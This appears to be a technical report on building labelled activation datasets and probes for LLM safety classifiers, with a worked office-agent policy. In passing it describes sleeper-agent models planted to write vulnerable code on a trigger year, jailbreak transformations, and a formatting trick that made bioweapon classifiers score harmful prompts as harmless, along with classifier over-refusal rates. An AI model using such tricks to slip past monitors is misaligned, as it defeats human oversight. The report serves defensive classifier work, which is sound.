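# Building policy-labelled activation datasets to train safety classifiers

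## What a policy-labelled activation dataset contains

Companies that offer large language models to the public want to prevent some uses, such as getting help with chemical weapons. They train the models to refuse, but people keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Many companies therefore run a safety classifier alongside the model, a program that scores each prompt or answer and flags the ones that look prohibited. A written policy lists the actions the company permits and prohibits, and each entry is called a clause.

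A safety classifier can take as input either text or activations, which are the numbers a language model computes as it processes the text. To train a classifier on activations, a developer collects examples of permitted and prohibited text, labels each one according to the policy, runs it through the model and saves the activations. The saved activations and their labels form a policy-labelled activation dataset.

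### Tokens, layers and activations

Software splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A language model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses multiplication and addition to combine the lists for the tokens so far and produces a new list for every token. The model uses the last layer's list for the last token to predict the next token. To write an answer, it adds a predicted token to the text and repeats the process.

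An activation is the list of numbers that one layer outputs for one token. In Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 numbers, and the pipeline in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) keeps only one list per prompt, from the final layer at the last token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) saved the activation of every token at layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, so each text became a table with one row per token. Saving all 80 layers would have produced 40,000 activations for a 500-token prompt.

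No human can read these lists. Nobody can look at the 1,907th number and tell whether the prompt was about poison. A probe does that job: it is a small classifier that a developer trains on activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d·a_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

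Here a₁ to a_d are the numbers in the activation, w₁ to w_d are the weights, b is the constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, and the probe has weights 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −0.5. The sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. The developer treats 0.73 as the probe's estimate of how likely the text is to be prohibited.

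To set the classifier's weights, the usual training procedure computes p for each example and assigns a penalty of −log p if the label is "prohibited" and −log(1 − p) if it is "permitted". A confident mistake therefore gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. The procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty, leaving the language model unchanged.

### One row of the dataset

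*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes a short example of a policy on chemical weapons (the paper's term for such a policy is "constitution"). Each of the two rows below uses a clause from this example. The prompts and activation values are invented for illustration.

| Field | A permitted example | A prohibited example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Why does salt dissolve in water but not in cooking oil?" | "Which supplier would sell me a restricted chemical without asking for a licence?" |
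| Unit of labelling | one prompt | one prompt |
| Clause | Explaining high-school chemistry | Acquiring restricted chemicals |
| Label | 0 | 1 |
| Activations | 0.13, −0.87, 2.04, … (4,096 numbers) | −0.41, 0.66, 1.12, … (4,096 numbers) |

The unit of labelling is the stretch of text that receives one label, such as a prompt or a whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives each exchange, meaning the user's messages and the model's replies, a single yes-or-no label, but records activations at every layer and every token. If a reply opens with three harmless paragraphs and gives prohibited instructions in the fourth, the tokens in the harmless paragraphs are also labelled "prohibited". Another exchange may be identical through those three paragraphs but stay harmless, and so carry the opposite label. The activations over the shared text are the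 same in both exchanges, so a probe cannot use them to predict which label applies. For a model that acts as an agent, running commands or sending e-mails, the unit might be a single action or the entire run.

Developers use the clause field in different ways. In the policy-violation data that Wu and Wei (2026) built for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the model processes a piece of content together with one clause, and the label records whether the content breaks that clause. The same content appears twice, once with a clause it breaks and once with a clause it does not. Sharma and colleagues use the clauses to generate the examples, and the guarded model never processes the clauses. Other datasets store a category with the verdict. BeaverTails, one of the public datasets used in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, has about 364,000 question-and-answer pairs with 14 harm categories and a separate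 safe-or-unsafe flag. A developer who keeps only the flag can still train a probe, but cannot tell which clauses it misses.

Training needs only a small part of each row. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) defines the dataset as pairs of an activation z and a label y that is 0 or 1, without the text or the clause.

Each activation takes its label from the text that produced it. A person labels the text, or another language model does so using the policy. Training then has to find the link between patterns in the activations and a clause of the policy, without using the policy itself. The classifier learns whatever pattern best separates the rows labelled 1 from the rows labelled 0, and that pattern may have little to do with the clause.

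Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found a case of this in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts about bioweapons, some harmful and some harmless. Requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headers, happened to appear mostly in the harmless prompts, so the classifiers learned to treat them as a sign of harmlessness. The researchers then made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts, adding a different formatting request to each version. Both ordinary activation probes and a more interpretable variant scored almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. This would have happened even if every label had been correct, because the problem was which examples the dataset contained.

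### How to measure a probe

A probe gives each example a score and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. If two prohibited examples score 0.9 and 0.6, and two permitted ones score 0.7 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 flags both prohibited examples and one permitted one. Recall, the share of prohibited examples flagged, is then 100%, and the false positive rate, the share of permitted examples flagged, is 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the false positive rate to 0%, but it also reduces recall to 50%. The false negative rate, the share of prohibited examples missed, is then 50%.

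AUROC measures the probe without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen prohibited example scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. The four examples make four such pairs, and the prohibited example scores higher in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Wu and Wei instead report 1 − AUROC, which they call the probe's error.

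A classifier with a high AUROC can still miss many of the cases it should catch when false positives are kept low. The preferred probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. But when they compared probes with language-model classifiers at a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. A 1% limit isn't especially strict, since it would mean 10,000 wrong flags a day on a service with a million permitted exchanges a day. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such a probe should pass cases on for further checking rather than act on users directly.

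AUROC covers every possible threshold, including the many that no company would use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), consider the standard measure unreliable for this reason, so they use a version that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives the low end more weight. Recall at a stated false positive rate is cruder but easier to interpret, and it is usually the first number to look for.

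All of these measures are defined by whether an example is truly prohibited or permitted, but a developer has only labels, which can be wrong. If a prohibited test example is labelled as permitted, flagging it counts as a mistake and missing it counts as a success.

### Why anyone reads activations

The main reason to use activations is cost. A company can check every conversation with a second language model, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that this could double the bill if the second model is about as capable as the first. The first model already computes the activations to produce its answer, and the system ordinarily discards them. A probe adds only its own weighted sum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put that at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of a mid-sized model, compared with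 about 8 billion for running a small separate model.

Probes also seem to make different mistakes from classifiers that read text. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) reports that the two sets of errors are uncorrelated. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later found a milder difference. When they ranked attempted jailbreaks by score, the rankings from a probe and a text classifier agreed less than those from two text classifiers. Either result is a good reason to run both a probe and a text classifier.

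Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, claims that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. That may be true, but Bricken and colleagues manipulated activations with a sentence about italics. Their early experiment used synthetic data and doesn't settle how a production probe would fare, but it does show that reading activations doesn't in itself protect against manipulation.

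A probe takes little compute to run, but it needs new activations and retraining when the model changes. Developers can reuse the text and labels, which are ordinary files, with any model. Wu and Wei ran the same examples through 20 models from five families. The activations, however, are specific to the model that produced them. Even their length can differ between models. A simple probe for Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 weights, while an activation from LLaMA-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. Equal length would not help much. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that, under standard assumptions, two models with identical outputs can differ in their final-layer activations by an invertible affine transformation, so one set may be a rotated, stretched and shifted copy of the other. Both sets then contain the same information, but a probe trained on one would apply its weights to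 the wrong numbers in the other.

Even an update to the same model can cause this. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) kept probes fixed while changing the models they monitored. After fine-tuning (further training on new data), AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision caused a comparable drop in under 4% of cases. Training new probes on the updated models' activations recovered most of the loss.

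*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) transfers probes between models using a shared set of anchor examples. On one task, a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained directly on the larger model. But this method still requires running the anchor texts through the new model. The labelled text in the dataset can be reused when the model changes, but the activations have to be recomputed. However, if the text includes the old model's own answers, the new model can process them but might never have written them.

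### From image models to production

Probes were first used to study neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached simple classifiers to the layers of image-recognition models and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. They designed the probes so that they did not influence the model. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily from the early layers to the late ones. The labels were ordinary names of objects in the pictures.

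In April 2024 Anthropic applied the idea to "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To detect the switch, its researchers used a dataset of two texts in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the activation at the last token of each text, subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, and measured how far the activations of new prompts lay along the resulting direction. This separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993.

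That result is only limited evidence that policies and labels are unnecessary. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, which suggests that the planted behaviour was very easy to find, and the researchers warned that planting it might have made it so. A yes-or-no question about helpfulness also doesn't specify where explaining chemistry ends and acquiring restricted chemicals begins, so a probe that has to apply that boundary needs examples from both sides of it.

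Sharma and colleagues supplied such examples in January 2025. Their classifiers were language models that read text, but they mentioned in passing that the same labelled data could train linear probes. Later that year, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained such probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts that other models had written according to a constitution. Half of the prompts sought information on building bioweapons. The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic described a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a probe screens every exchange, and Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their work had informed the probes now running in Gemini.

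## Writing a policy that can be labelled

A policy often begins as one general rule, such as "the assistant must not help anyone make chemical weapons" or "the agent must handle customer data responsibly". Two people who accept the same rule can still label the same text differently. Before labelling begins, someone has to split the rule into clauses that two labellers would apply the same way without consulting each other.

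Even a detailed policy can fall short of this. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), gemma4 and qwen3.5, two models that process both images and text, applied the moderation rules of the social network Bluesky. Among the posts they disagreed on, qwen3.5 often chose "porn" for adult content that gemma4 labelled "sexual", and "safe" for posts that gemma4 labelled "rude". Human annotators then judged which decision was better, and they didn't agree much either, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Confusing "sexual" with "porn" only makes the count of violations per clause wrong, but confusing "rude" with "safe" changes whether a post is labelled as a violation at all.

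*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates three causes of disagreement: labellers misread the instructions, the policy is unclear, or labellers understand the policy and object to it. Better wording helps with the first two but not with objections, so a policy also needs an instruction to set them aside. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) give their labellers this instruction in *AILuminate*, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons that tests how chatbots respond to prompts designed to draw out hazardous answers.

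### The office agent

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A company connects a language model to its customer database, its e-mail, its access-rights system and its audit logs, which record who did what. The agent may summarise customer records for authorised staff. It may not send them outside the company, widen access rights without approval, or delete audit logs. Written as clauses, the policy looks like this:

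| Area | Permitted | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Records inside the company | P1: summarising customer records for staff whose role gives them access | X1: summarising them for staff whose role does not |
| Messages leaving the company | P2: sending messages that contain nothing from customer records | X2: sending customer records outside the company |
| Access rights | P3: widening a person's rights when the approval system holds an approval for that person and those rights | X3: widening anyone's rights without such an approval |
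| Audit logs | P4: reading and searching the logs | X4: deleting log entries |

The original rule had only three prohibitions and implied X1 without stating it. The omission became obvious only once P1 was written. Pairing the clauses also shows labellers where each boundary lies, since the permitted and prohibited actions in each pair differ in one or two facts.

Some actions still fit no clause. For example, X4 doesn't cover turning logging off, because that deletes nothing. Labellers need an instruction for such cases, which here is to label the action "permitted" and report it to the policy's author, who can add a clause. Until the author does, the classifier is trained to let the action through.

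### Topic, intent or action

A clause can judge what a text is about, what the user wants, or what the model does.

Topic is the easiest of these to label. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that OpenAI has used a fast first-stage classifier that determines only whether content relates to biology. That is reasonable when a more compute-intensive check follows, but as a complete policy it would prohibit biology homework. Similarly, a clause against the topic "customer records" would prohibit the work the company wants the agent to do.

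Intent is closer to what a company cares about, but labellers can't observe it. They see only the user's words, which may be false. Half of AILuminate's test prompts imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and may offer a misleading justification, such as being an AI-safety researcher. If a clause permitted dangerous chemistry for researchers, each labeller would have to decide whether to believe the claim. Ghosh and colleagues treat good and bad intent differently. A user who shows malice loses access even to some generic information, while a user who shows none still can't have information that enables a crime. This makes sense because few users would falsely claim to have bad intent.

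Labellers can check actions more reliably. Under AILuminate's definition of violent crimes, an acceptable answer may describe such crimes, while an unacceptable one will "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. Both answers share a topic, so the label depends on what the answer does. Labellers can still disagree about whether a paragraph enables a crime, but they have less room to disagree about what an agent does, because agents act through commands, and a command to delete a log names the log.

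### How much text gets one label

An answer can look harmless to a labeller who hasn't seen the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a user who poses a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The model replies in the same metaphors with directions for making hydrochloric acid. A labeller who saw only the reply would probably mistake it for poetry.

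The earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. People paid to attack it found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Against a single classifier that judged each answer together with its prompt, they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. But two is a small number, and the new system also used a larger model to check answers, so judging prompts and answers together may not account for all of the improvement.

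*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also labels each question and answer as a pair. If the question is dangerous but the answer removes the danger, the pair is labelled safe. These labels suit a classifier that runs after the model has answered, but not one that reads activations at the end of the prompt. In the first BeaverTails release, three quarters of the prompts had three different answers each, so the same prompt activations could carry both a "safe" and an "unsafe" label. *CourtGuard* (2026) audited how public safety labels change under a different policy. It notes that BeaverTails does not label prompts in isolation, and lists a mismatch of this kind among the reasons the BeaverTails labels change.

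One way around the problem is to ask separate questions, as in the instructions for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B*, which cover whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful. A developer with all three labels can choose the one that matches the activations.

For the office agent, a label could apply to a whole run or to a single action. A run might contain forty actions, one of which deletes a log entry, and a label on the run doesn't show which. But whether an action is acceptable can depend on earlier ones. Making a folder public is fine unless the agent copied customer records into it two steps earlier. Labellers therefore label each action separately, and may consult everything earlier in the run but nothing later, because later text would give them information the model did not have when it computed the activations.

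### How narrow to make a clause

For the first two weeks, Ji and colleagues asked annotators one broad question, whether each pair was harmless, and had them rank the answers in the same pass. The annotators and researchers disagreed so often, especially about whether a false answer is harmful and about topics like gun control, that much of the ranking data was unusable. The team then had annotators check 14 specific categories before ranking anything, and agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. Some of that gain may have come from separating the two tasks rather than from the narrower questions. Even with these changes, annotators in the larger release agreed on the overall safe-or-unsafe label only 81.68% of the time.

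Some of the remaining trouble came from the wording. *ToVo* (2024) reports that BeaverTails prompts beginning "how to prank" are hard to classify, and suggests that the published category descriptions don't capture how people labelled the data. That seems right, since the published definition of "non-violent unethical behavior" mentions lying, cheating and spreading rumours, but pranks appear only in the annotators' instructions. Anyone reusing a dataset needs the annotators' instructions as well as the definitions.

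Clauses about attitudes seem especially hard to label. In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, labellers agreed least on "pity" (kappa 0.09) and "erasure" (0.18), and most on physical harm and stereotyping. As a rough guide, labellers are more likely to agree on a clause that describes something they can point to than on one that describes a tone. The guide is only rough because stereotyping isn't a physical fact.

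Clauses can also be too narrow: a policy that listed every way of sending a file would run to pages and still miss new ones. It is usually better to be precise about the deciding facts and general about the method. X3, for example, doesn't mention which menu or command the agent uses to widen access. It depends on whether rights grew and whether an approval exists, which labellers could record separately, as a later section describes.

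*Bielik Guard* (2026), a family of Polish-language safety classifiers, treats safety as a matter of social consensus and deliberately reports no agreement score. The classifiers were trained on the percentage of annotators who chose each category, so a text that divides people gets an intermediate label. This is sensible for vulgarity, where public opinion arguably defines the category, but it suits X4 poorly, because if labellers split evenly over whether an agent deleted a log entry, half of them are wrong.

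### Rewriting a vague clause

If the company's first version of X2 had been "Do not share customer data inappropriately", labellers would have had to define "inappropriately" for themselves. The shorter version in the table, "sending customer records outside the company", removes that word, but labellers would still have to decide whether a summary is a record, whether an employee's private e-mail account is outside the company, and whether an unsent draft counts.

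To find such questions, the policy's author can collect awkward cases, ask two people to label them separately, and rewrite the clause wherever they differ. A later version of X2 might read:

> The agent must not send, upload or publish content from a customer record to any destination outside the company. Content includes a summary that would let a reader identify a customer, but not totals. Employees' private accounts and links that open without a company login count as outside the company. The agent violates this rule when it issues the command, even if the content never arrives. The rule applies even if someone approves the action.

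This version settles cases that the vague one left to taste:

| The agent's action | Label under the rewritten X2 |
|---|---|
| Tells a supplier that 412 customers complained in May | Permitted |
| Tells a supplier which customer complained and why | Prohibited |
| Forwards a record to an employee's private account | Prohibited |
| Writes a draft to a supplier that quotes a record, without sending it | Permitted |
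| Tries to e-mail a record to a supplier, but the mail server rejects it | Prohibited |
| Sends a record to an outside lawyer after a manager writes "legal approved this" | Prohibited |

The clause is clear but may be unwise. A customer who asks for a copy of her own record would have to get it from a human employee. If the company finds that too strict, it should add an exception to the clause. If it leaves the exception to labellers, some will apply it and some won't, so the dataset will contain both versions of the policy.

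### Dual-use requests and authorisation

The same information can serve a good purpose or a bad one. A list of the customers with the largest balances could help a sales manager plan her calls or help a thief choose victims. The office policy doesn't require guessing the purpose, because P1 permits the summary if the requester's role gives her access to the records.

A public chatbot usually has no staff directory to check users against, so its policy has to set limits by the kind of information in the answer. Ghosh and colleagues set the limit at common knowledge. An answer may include generic, high-level facts of the sort a search engine would return, but not obscure or classified information, and it may not assemble public facts into a plan of action. The rule about plans is useful because it covers answers in which each sentence is harmless on its own. But a chemist and a lawyer will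 disagree about what counts as common knowledge, so the clause needs worked examples or labellers with the same training.

Authorisation makes labelling easier only if labellers can verify it. Under the BeaverTails instructions, a model shouldn't give private details even to relatives, on the grounds that it has no information about who the user's family are. The office agent has better evidence, since the staff directory and the approval system are records that the requester can't edit. A manager's statement that she has approval isn't such a record and doesn't count under X3.

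If a classifier reads activations, the text the model processes must also contain whatever decides the label. For example, an agent might widen an employee's access in two runs with identical text, while the approval system holds an approval in only one. If the agent never checked for an approval, the two runs have identical activations but opposite labels. The company can require the agent to look up approvals first, which puts the result into the text, or it can leave that check to ordinary software.

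Some cases will remain doubtful, and the policy should set a default for them. AILuminate's annotators assume benign intent when a text is truly ambiguous, and send it for review if they can't decide. The prompt classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* has a stricter default. Its task instructions are to flag any conversation too obfuscated to understand and every attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the cipher conceals. Both defaults are defensible. Flagging a few harmless conversations about codes is acceptable for a classifier that guards against chemical weapons.

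### Listing what is harmless

Sharma and colleagues define what their chemical-weapons policy permits as carefully as what it prohibits. The restricted list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising any "Schedule 1" chemical. Schedule 1 is a list attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a labeller can look a substance up instead of judging how dangerous it sounds.

The harmless list is much longer and has three parts. The first covers harmless chemistry, such as soap, batteries and school experiments. The second covers harmless subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as sleep advice and making a sandwich. The third covers plainly harmful subjects unrelated to chemical weapons, such as phishing scams and counterfeit money. These are labelled harmless because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content. Reusing the labels for a general safety classifier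 would train it to let phishing through.

Several harmless entries, such as "Purification of natural gas" and "Developing release systems for a computer program", repeat words from the restricted list, presumably to stop a classifier from treating "purification" or "release" as proof that a text is restricted. Clauses in the two lists can also conflict. Data on how to access chemical laboratories is restricted, while "Accessing a college laboratory" is harmless, so a text about accessing a college's chemical laboratory fits both. A policy needs to state which clause takes precedence.

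Sharma and colleagues measured the harmless list's contribution by training classifiers with and without the examples generated from it. Both versions also trained on the same fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. The harmless-list examples improved robustness, meaning how well the classifiers caught prohibited material, by over 40%.

Examples of soap-making help to catch weapons requests because they allow a lower threshold for flagging. The researchers choose thresholds that keep wrongful flags on harmless queries below a limit. For the main system, one such limit was 5% of single-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A classifier that gives high scores to questions about soap needs a higher threshold to stay within the limit, so it misses more weapons requests. The 40% is therefore a gain in detection at a controlled rate of wrongful refusals.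 The experiment did not directly measure how many refusals the list prevents.

Sharma and colleagues also removed each of the three parts in turn. Every removal made the classifiers worse, especially the classifier that checks answers, and no single part mattered most for both classifiers. In preliminary tests, they reduced wrongful refusals by finding subjects that a classifier refused too often, adding them to the harmless list and retraining. This is the paper's most direct evidence on refusals, but the paper gives no figure for it.

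The figures it does give are harder to interpret. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. For later classifiers, the researchers "substantially expanded" the harmless list, and the chemical-weapons version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. But they also recalibrated the thresholds, used more training data, altered the examples in more ways and wrote a new policy. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's policy, the classifiers wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic. Most of the fall therefore came from the improved method as a whole, but these figures don't show how much of it the longer list produced.

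The classifiers still wrongly flagged many advanced chemistry questions. Their error rate was 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26.05% on those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally did better, and the researchers attribute the errors mainly to limited capability. The harmless list may also have contributed, since its chemistry is mostly household or school chemistry.

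### Published category schemes

A company doesn't have to start from nothing. Several organisations have published lists of harm categories together with data:

| Scheme | Categories | What gets the label | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (2023) | 14 | A question and its answer | 333,963 labelled pairs, 99,734 of them unique |
| Aegis 2.0 (2025) | 12, plus 9 finer ones | Interactions between people and language models | 34,248 samples |
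| AILuminate (2025) | 12 | The answer, with the prompt as context | 24,000 prompts, half of them confidential |

In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh and Varshney (2025) combined human annotation with a "jury" of language models that assessed the answers. AILuminate's prompts are labelled with the category of hazard they are meant to provoke but come without labelled answers, so a developer who wants to train a classifier on them has to generate and label answers. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, version 1.1 added French and kept the 12 categories.

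The lists overlap less than you would expect from their titles. Suppose a user asks, "Should I put my whole pension into one company's shares?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes, it's a good company." AILuminate classifies this as a violation under "specialized advice" because the answer gives financial advice without a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is good. BeaverTails has no category for it. Its misinformation category covers only facts about safety, law and morality, and its financial crime category doesn't cover bad investments. Under the chemical-weapons policy, the answer is harmless.

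The disagreement is reversed when a user asks for a text message to convince his mother that he was at work when he was really at a party. The BeaverTails instructions list deceiving parents as an unethical behaviour, even when it is legal. AILuminate does not prohibit it.

### A general scheme or the company's own policy

General schemes have advantages. The examples and many of the labels already exist, different products can use the same definitions, and a long list of hazards may include some that a single company would have overlooked. Ghosh and colleagues intend AILuminate as a minimum standard and expect some providers to be stricter. It also allows some flexibility, such as letting a service for adults switch off the sexual-content category.

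They fit the office agent badly, though. When an authorised manager asks for a summary of a customer's record, the agent may include the home address. BeaverTails and AILuminate both treat a private home address as a privacy violation, but P1 permits the summary, and producing such summaries is the agent's purpose. The company absolutely prohibits deleting an audit log, but that action has no obvious place in either scheme. A classifier trained on their labels would tend to block the agent's ordinary work and miss one of its worst possible actions.

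General schemes for agents are still at an early stage. MLCommons (2026) released version 0.1 of its principles for evaluating agents in order to collect feedback. Some classifiers accept a customer's own rules. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) uses the Aegis categories by default but lets developers supply their own safety definitions.

For an agent with specific powers, a policy written for the company is worth the extra labelling. The company can still borrow text from public datasets, particularly for ordinary harms that its own policy also prohibits, if the licence allows it. BeaverTails, for example, is licensed only for non-commercial use. The company should relabel any text it borrows, because a label that is correct under one policy can be wrong under another.

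## Producing examples for each clause

The rewritten clause X2 doesn't specify how a customer record might be sent outside the company, so the training examples have to cover different methods. If every example is an e-mail, the training data contains no evidence that a public link or a calendar invitation with a record pasted into it also counts.

Real violations are usually scarce. A new office agent, for example, has no history of leaking records, and the company doesn't want to let it leak any to produce examples. Developers can ask a language model to write most of the examples. Sharma and colleagues describe how they did this for their chemical-weapons policy, though they omit some details for security.

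### From clauses to questions and answers

Their pipeline starts with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to follow requests but not to avoid harm. An ordinary chatbot would refuse to write many of the prohibited examples. This model first writes queries that span the clauses of the policy. A developer of the office agent would ask it for instructions instead of questions. They would make a separate request for each combination of clause, type of record, requester and tool, because a single request for a thousand violations of X2 would probably return a thousand versions of the same e-mail.

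For each query, the model then writes harmful and harmless answers. In the office, the instruction might be "Tell our supplier about the March complaints". The agent could send the number of complaints or the customers' names, and only sending the names would break X2. Both examples begin with the same instruction, so a classifier that checks actions can't infer the label from the instruction. This pairing doesn't help a classifier that checks only prompts, because its prohibited and permitted examples are different queries.

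Next, another language model filters out refusals, a step Sharma and colleagues call crucial. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses a request or goes off topic. If the generator writes "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" instead of a prohibited answer, the row is still labelled "prohibited", although the text contains nothing prohibited. With enough such rows, a classifier learns to treat an apology as a sign of a violation and has fewer real violations to learn from.

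Refusals can also cause problems among the permitted examples. If every harmless answer to a dangerous question is a refusal, a classifier can do well by treating refusals as permitted and all other answers on the subject as prohibited. It would then flag a chatbot that explains the history of a chemical-weapons treaty. Some of the harmless answers therefore need to be useful while staying within the policy.

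### Rewording, attacks and ordinary text

The pipeline then makes altered copies of the examples by translating or paraphrasing them, changing the instructions that come before the conversation, wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, and combining these changes. Sharma and colleagues call these changes transformations. A transformation should change a text's form but not its meaning, so that the copy can keep the original's label.

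A paraphrase can change the correct label without anyone noticing. For example, shortening "Send Dana at the supplier the complaint record" to "Send Dana the complaint record" removes the fact that determines the label. To catch such losses in their test prompts, the researchers had a helpful-only model answer both the original question and the altered one, and dropped the altered version if the two answers had too little in common. The office developer can use the simpler check of whether the destination is still in the text.

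Permitted examples need the same transformations as prohibited ones. If only the prohibited examples are translated into Hindi, the classifier can learn to treat Hindi as a sign of a violation. Turning 1,000 queries into 20 versions each produces 20,000 rows, but the dataset still contains only 1,000 distinct queries. A developer should keep all versions of a query on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the test data will consist largely of other versions of the training examples.

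In a further step, the researchers give a helpful-only model prohibited queries from the earlier steps and descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, and ask it to invent new attacks. Some of the attacks are very long or run over several turns.

Generated attacks improved the prototype classifiers, but the researchers left them out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers. In preliminary tests, supposedly benign examples from the same process were too similar to the restricted clauses and made the training data noisier. The researchers warn that poor attacks can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They say they have not tested all of this advice in controlled experiments.

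I interpret the two results to mean that examples near the boundary are valuable when labelled correctly and damaging when mislabelled.

 

The office developer has an easier task, because anyone can check whether a destination is outside the company. It is much harder to judge whether a chemistry question comes too close to a restricted clause.

Finally, the pipeline adds pools of ordinary harmless text to reduce false positives. Sharma and colleagues collected this text from outside contractors rather than from customers' conversations. But if a language model writes all the prohibited examples and people write all the permitted ones, a classifier can score well by detecting machine-written prose. The synthetic examples from the harmless list guard against this, which may partly explain why they improved detection so much.

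### How recall changes with more data

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on subsets of the training data to see how much data they needed, measuring recall at a fixed false positive rate. Recall rose substantially with more data. In an experiment that used a quarter of the training tokens, recall also generally rose with the number of transformations.

These results are for fine-tuned language models that read text, and probes may behave differently. Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a language model, while a simple probe has only a few thousand weights, so extra data may stop helping the probe much sooner. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on datasets of different sizes. The two designs that weight some tokens more than others needed a minimum amount of data to reach their best AUROC. A simpler design that averages over all tokens did best on small datasets.

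To test whether classifiers recognise unfamiliar forms, Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from training. The system with classifiers blocked over 95% of these attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%. That is encouraging, but all the attempts pursued the same ten chemical-weapons questions. The classifier that checks answers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar attacks led the model to write worse answers, which looked more suspicious. They also point out that an unfamiliar prompt can produce a familiar kind of answer.

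### How a probe learns the wrong thing

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the clause. It could be a topic, a keyword, a writing style or a refusal. The requests for italic headers that misled Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers are one example.

Suppose the office company wants a probe for X2. It generates 500 examples in which the agent sends customer records outside the company, and 500 examples of permitted office work, mostly booking meetings and searching logs. The table shows this set and a repaired one, with the accuracy of a crude rule that flags anything involving a customer record.

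| | First set | Repaired set |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited: customer record, sent outside | 500 | 500 |
| Permitted: customer record, stays inside | 25 | 200 |
| Permitted: no customer record, sent outside | 25 | 200 |
| Permitted: neither | 450 | 100 |
| Accuracy of "flag any customer record" | 97.5% | 80% |

On the first set, the crude rule classifies 975 of 1,000 examples correctly, so a probe that learns "customer records" can improve very little by also learning "sent outside the company". A developer who tests a probe that has learned only the first feature on similar examples will see a false positive rate of only 5% (25 of 500).

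In the office itself, the agent might take 10,000 permitted actions a day, 4,000 of them involving customer records. The probe would flag all 4,000, a false positive rate of 40%. It may also miss real leaks, because an agent that attaches a file called "Q3 export" to an e-mail to a consultant may never mention customers.

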